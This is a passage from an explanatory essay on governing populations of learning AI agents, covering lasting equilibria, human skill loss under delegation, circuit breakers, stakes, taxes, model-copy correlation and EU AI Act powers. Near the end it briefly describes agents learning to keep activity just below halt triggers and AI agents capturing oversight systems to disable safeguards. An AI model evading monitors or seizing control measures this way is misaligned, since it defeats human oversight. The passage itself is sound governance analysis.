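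A second example, from radiology, is more likely to involve a lasting change. Junior radiologists train on scans that an AI has already marked, senior radiologists lose skills they no longer practise, and the AI learns from doctors who confirm its suggestions. Switching off the AI would not immediately restore the lost skills.

To calculate the risk before a release, someone has to choose W, find the equilibria and predict how everyone will adapt. No data exist on how people respond to a system that has never operated at scale, and a prediction can change their response. A fixed set of test questions doesn't help, because the questions don't adapt to the system that answers them. Trivedi and colleagues propose testing AI systems among agents that keep learning, and they find that no existing test meets all their requirements. Designers of such a test would have to decide how far each agent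 reasons about the others' reasoning, which could affect which equilibrium the agents reach.

### People who come to rely on AI

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model one person who does some tasks alone and delegates the rest to an AI. The person's skill is θ, the AI's skill is a, and the share of tasks delegated is p. Both skills lie between 0 and 1. Over time,

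θ changes at the rate θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

p changes at the rate κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

where Δ sets how fast unused skill fades and κ how fast habits change. Practice raises skill and delegation lowers it, while delegation grows whenever the AI does better work than the person.

Almost every starting point leads either to full skill with no delegation or to complete delegation with no skill. If Δ is 2 and the person's and the AI's skills are both 0.5, the person ends up without skill if they start by delegating more than a third of their tasks. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the threshold for the same person is at most 11%. A better AI therefore makes more starting points lead to no skill. It can also improve the person's results at first, so a short trial could look like a success even if the person later does worse than they would have without AI.

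The formulas also show when a temporary limit on delegation would have a lasting effect. Suppose an employer holds delegation at 10% until the person's skill settles at about 0.82, then lifts the limit. If the AI's skill is 0.5, the person goes on to reach full skill. If the AI's skill has meanwhile risen to 0.9, the threshold is at most about 5%, and the person gradually loses their skill.

In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) study a population whose members copy people who are doing well. The payoff from unaided work equals a person's skill, which is at most 1. In the main example, the payoff from AI-assisted work is b − 0.25x, where b is the basic benefit of AI and x is the share of people using it. This payoff falls as more people use AI because AI-assisted work becomes less original.

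If b rises slowly, most people work unaided until it reaches about 0.96, and then most switch to AI. If b falls again, they stay with AI until it drops to about 0.79. Suppose b is normally 0.85 and a long promotional offer raises it to 1. After the offer ends, people keep using AI, and in the model the average payoff is about 0.6, down from about 1 before the offer. A regulator could reverse the change by pushing b below 0.79 for long enough, perhaps with a tax.

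In this example, widespread AI use is a rest point because people compare only current results. It would not be an equilibrium if they planned ahead, since anyone who worked unaided for long enough would recover their skill and get a payoff of nearly 1. Support during retraining could therefore help people one at a time, without having to move a large share of the population at once. In a simpler version of the model, where the payoff from unaided work depends on the population's average skill, the two thresholds are much further apart, at about 0.93 and 0.33.

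Neither study fits its model to data on real workers. Frigerio and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had used AI assistance later performed worse without it, but note that these experiments don't establish lasting skill losses.

### Halts, entry rules, penalties and taxes

Researchers at Google DeepMind have made some of the most detailed proposals for governing AI agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) discusses markets where agents trade with one another, partly separated from the human economy so that a crash doesn't spread to it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) adds safeguards in case many limited agents together become as capable as an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do. It argues that such a group may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because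 regulators can observe transactions more easily than the reasoning inside one system.

If some agents suddenly traded much faster or took an unusual share of computing power, the proposed circuit breaker would first charge them more or limit how often they could act. In an emergency, it would pause all non-essential activity until overseers had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

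A pause alone does not change the agents' payoffs or what they have learned, so agents that have settled on B will still choose B afterwards. A pause could help if each agent is reacting mainly to the others' latest moves, as trading programs may have done in 2010. Slowing only some agents is riskier, because the others keep learning from an altered mix of partners. Tomašev and colleagues cite Orseau and Armstrong's work on reliable ways to stop agents, but its guarantees do not extend to groups of agents that learn from one another.

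Entry rules would require every agent to have a legally identified owner and pass safety tests. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay more for certified agents.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that automated overseers could temporarily freeze suspicious accounts and that regulators could revoke an agent's credentials. Even a short freeze can change which equilibrium the agents settle into. If 55 of 100 agents play A, freezing ten B-players raises A's share of the remaining agents to 61%. If the freeze lasts until those remaining agents have all moved to A, the ten will also do better by playing A when they return. A mistaken freeze can have equally lasting effects. If 62 agents play A and overseers wrongly freeze six of them, A's share falls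 to 59.6% and the others start moving to B.

An agent would also have to deposit a stake before taking on high-stakes work, and would lose it for malicious or negligent conduct. This deters agents only if they or their owners take the possible loss into account. A language model can read the rule, but a simple Q-learner learns to avoid the penalty only by losing stakes.

Taxes would make agents pay for the harm they do to others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with 95% redundant text would pay a high fee, because duplicates make searches slower and less accurate for everyone. The fee has to stay in force, because without it adding duplicates would be free again.

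A small charge on every transaction could discourage floods of messages. A fixed charge doesn't change the difference in payoff between A and B, so it avoids the danger of the 75% tax on earnings described earlier, which could move a population from the better equilibrium to the worse one. But it may drive out agents that earn little per transaction, which could still change the balance between A and B.

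*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, proposes measures that act directly on how agents learn. In critical systems, regulators could require agents to return to earlier strategies, limit the size and frequency of their learning updates, or control whether different models update at the same time. They could also cap the number of agents that interact.

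Restoring an earlier strategy works only if enough agents return to it together. In a population of 100 agents that has settled on B, if fewer than 61 return to A, they soon learn to play B again.

Requiring a variety of models is the least developed proposal. Tomašev and colleagues recommend research into protocols that maintain diversity but don't specify a mix, and in the pricing experiments a difference in model size alone barely lowered prices. Variety could also have an unwanted effect on human users. In Frigerio and colleagues' model, more diverse AI output lowers, from 0.79 to 0.65, the point at which people return to unaided work, because AI users lose less from producing similar work. The point at which they first switch to AI hardly changes.

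### Identical copies and developer updates

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that a handful of models could make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. Copies of the same model might all make the same mistake at the same time, which rarely happens with human decision-makers such as shopkeepers.

Shared errors among copies of a model could make a good equilibrium much less durable. Suppose a population of 100 agents consists of ten copies of each of ten models, and all copies of a model err together. The population is then as fragile as a group of ten independent agents. At an error rate of 10%, it leaves all-A about once in 600 rounds, compared with once in 2 × 10¹⁵ rounds if all 100 agents erred independently. Real copies have different instructions and histories, so their errors would overlap only partly.

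Copies may also react alike when a pause ends. If they all resume at once with the same information, they could immediately repeat the behaviour that caused the pause. Restarting them in small groups would reduce this risk, though the first to restart might gain an advantage.

The same similarity gives developers unusual power to select an equilibrium. If one model runs 61 of the 100 agents, its developer can move the population from all-B to all-A with a single update, provided those agents keep playing A until the others have learned to follow. An update made for an unrelated reason could move the population from all-A back to all-B if it makes 41 agents start again with B.

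Updates also limit how long an intervention's effect lasts, because the new version of an agent may not behave as the old one had learned to. How much an update erases depends on where the agents store what they have learned. New model parameters replace the old ones, but an agent's notes and transaction records remain unless its operator deletes them. Developers can't force an update on people who have downloaded a model and run it themselves.

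People can't return to an earlier state as quickly as AI systems can. Trivedi and colleagues point out that an AI system can change in days, while skills, routines and laws take weeks to years. A developer could restore last month's model overnight, but that wouldn't restore the skills its users had lost.

### Legal powers over deployed models

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models and require their providers to reduce risks. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

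The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include harm to society as a whole, so a shift to a worse equilibrium could count. But the Commission's powers apply to one provider's model at a time, and the article on restrictions and withdrawals doesn't address how other companies' agents would respond.

How owners replace withdrawn agents could matter more than the withdrawal itself. If all 100 agents play A, removing 45 leaves the other 55 playing A. But if the owners replace those 45 with agents that start by playing B, A's share falls to 55% and the whole population moves to B. Before acting, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the provider, which could give owners time to replace their agents gradually.

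Competition law can reach the learning process itself. The RealPage settlement, for example, restricts the data on which the company may train its models.

### Unknown basins, disputed goals and hidden triggers

Choosing between these measures requires some idea of which starting points lead to which equilibria. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria can be hard to identify and that no single party may be able to see the whole system. There may not even be a stable equilibrium. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes theoretical results in which learning agents cycle or behave chaotically, and in some of these results such behavior becomes more common as the number of agents grows. When the report appeared in February 2025, its authors knew of no such chaos among the most advanced AI systems.

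People may also disagree about which equilibrium is better. If two agents earn 5 each at one equilibrium, and 9 and 2 at another, the second has the higher total but leaves one agent much worse off. Trivedi and colleagues argue that people affected by decisions with such consequences need procedures for challenging them.

Central control over registration and halts is also dangerous. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a group of AI agents, could capture the system and disable its safeguards or use them against others. Whoever controlled the system could also choose the equilibrium that suited them best.

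Agents could also learn to avoid a fixed trigger, for example by keeping their trading just below the rate that causes a halt. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend triggers that change and stay hidden. But secrecy makes an intervention harder to challenge, and penalties deter agents only if they or their owners know what conduct to avoid. A regulator could publish the prohibited conduct and the penalties while keeping secret the measurements that start an investigation.

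Trivedi and colleagues disagree with people who would prefer to wait until AI agents have caused clear harm. They argue that a technology becomes hard to correct once society depends on it. Hysteresis strengthens this argument, but it also makes a mistaken early intervention harder to undo.

Small trials could reduce the risk of both errors. Tomašev and colleagues suggest testing agent markets on tasks such as running a university's energy grid or allocating water in one farming district. The thresholds may not carry over to larger markets, since a few agents making errors at once can tip a small population into a different equilibrium. But the organisers could withdraw each measure during the trial and see whether the agents returned to their old behaviour.
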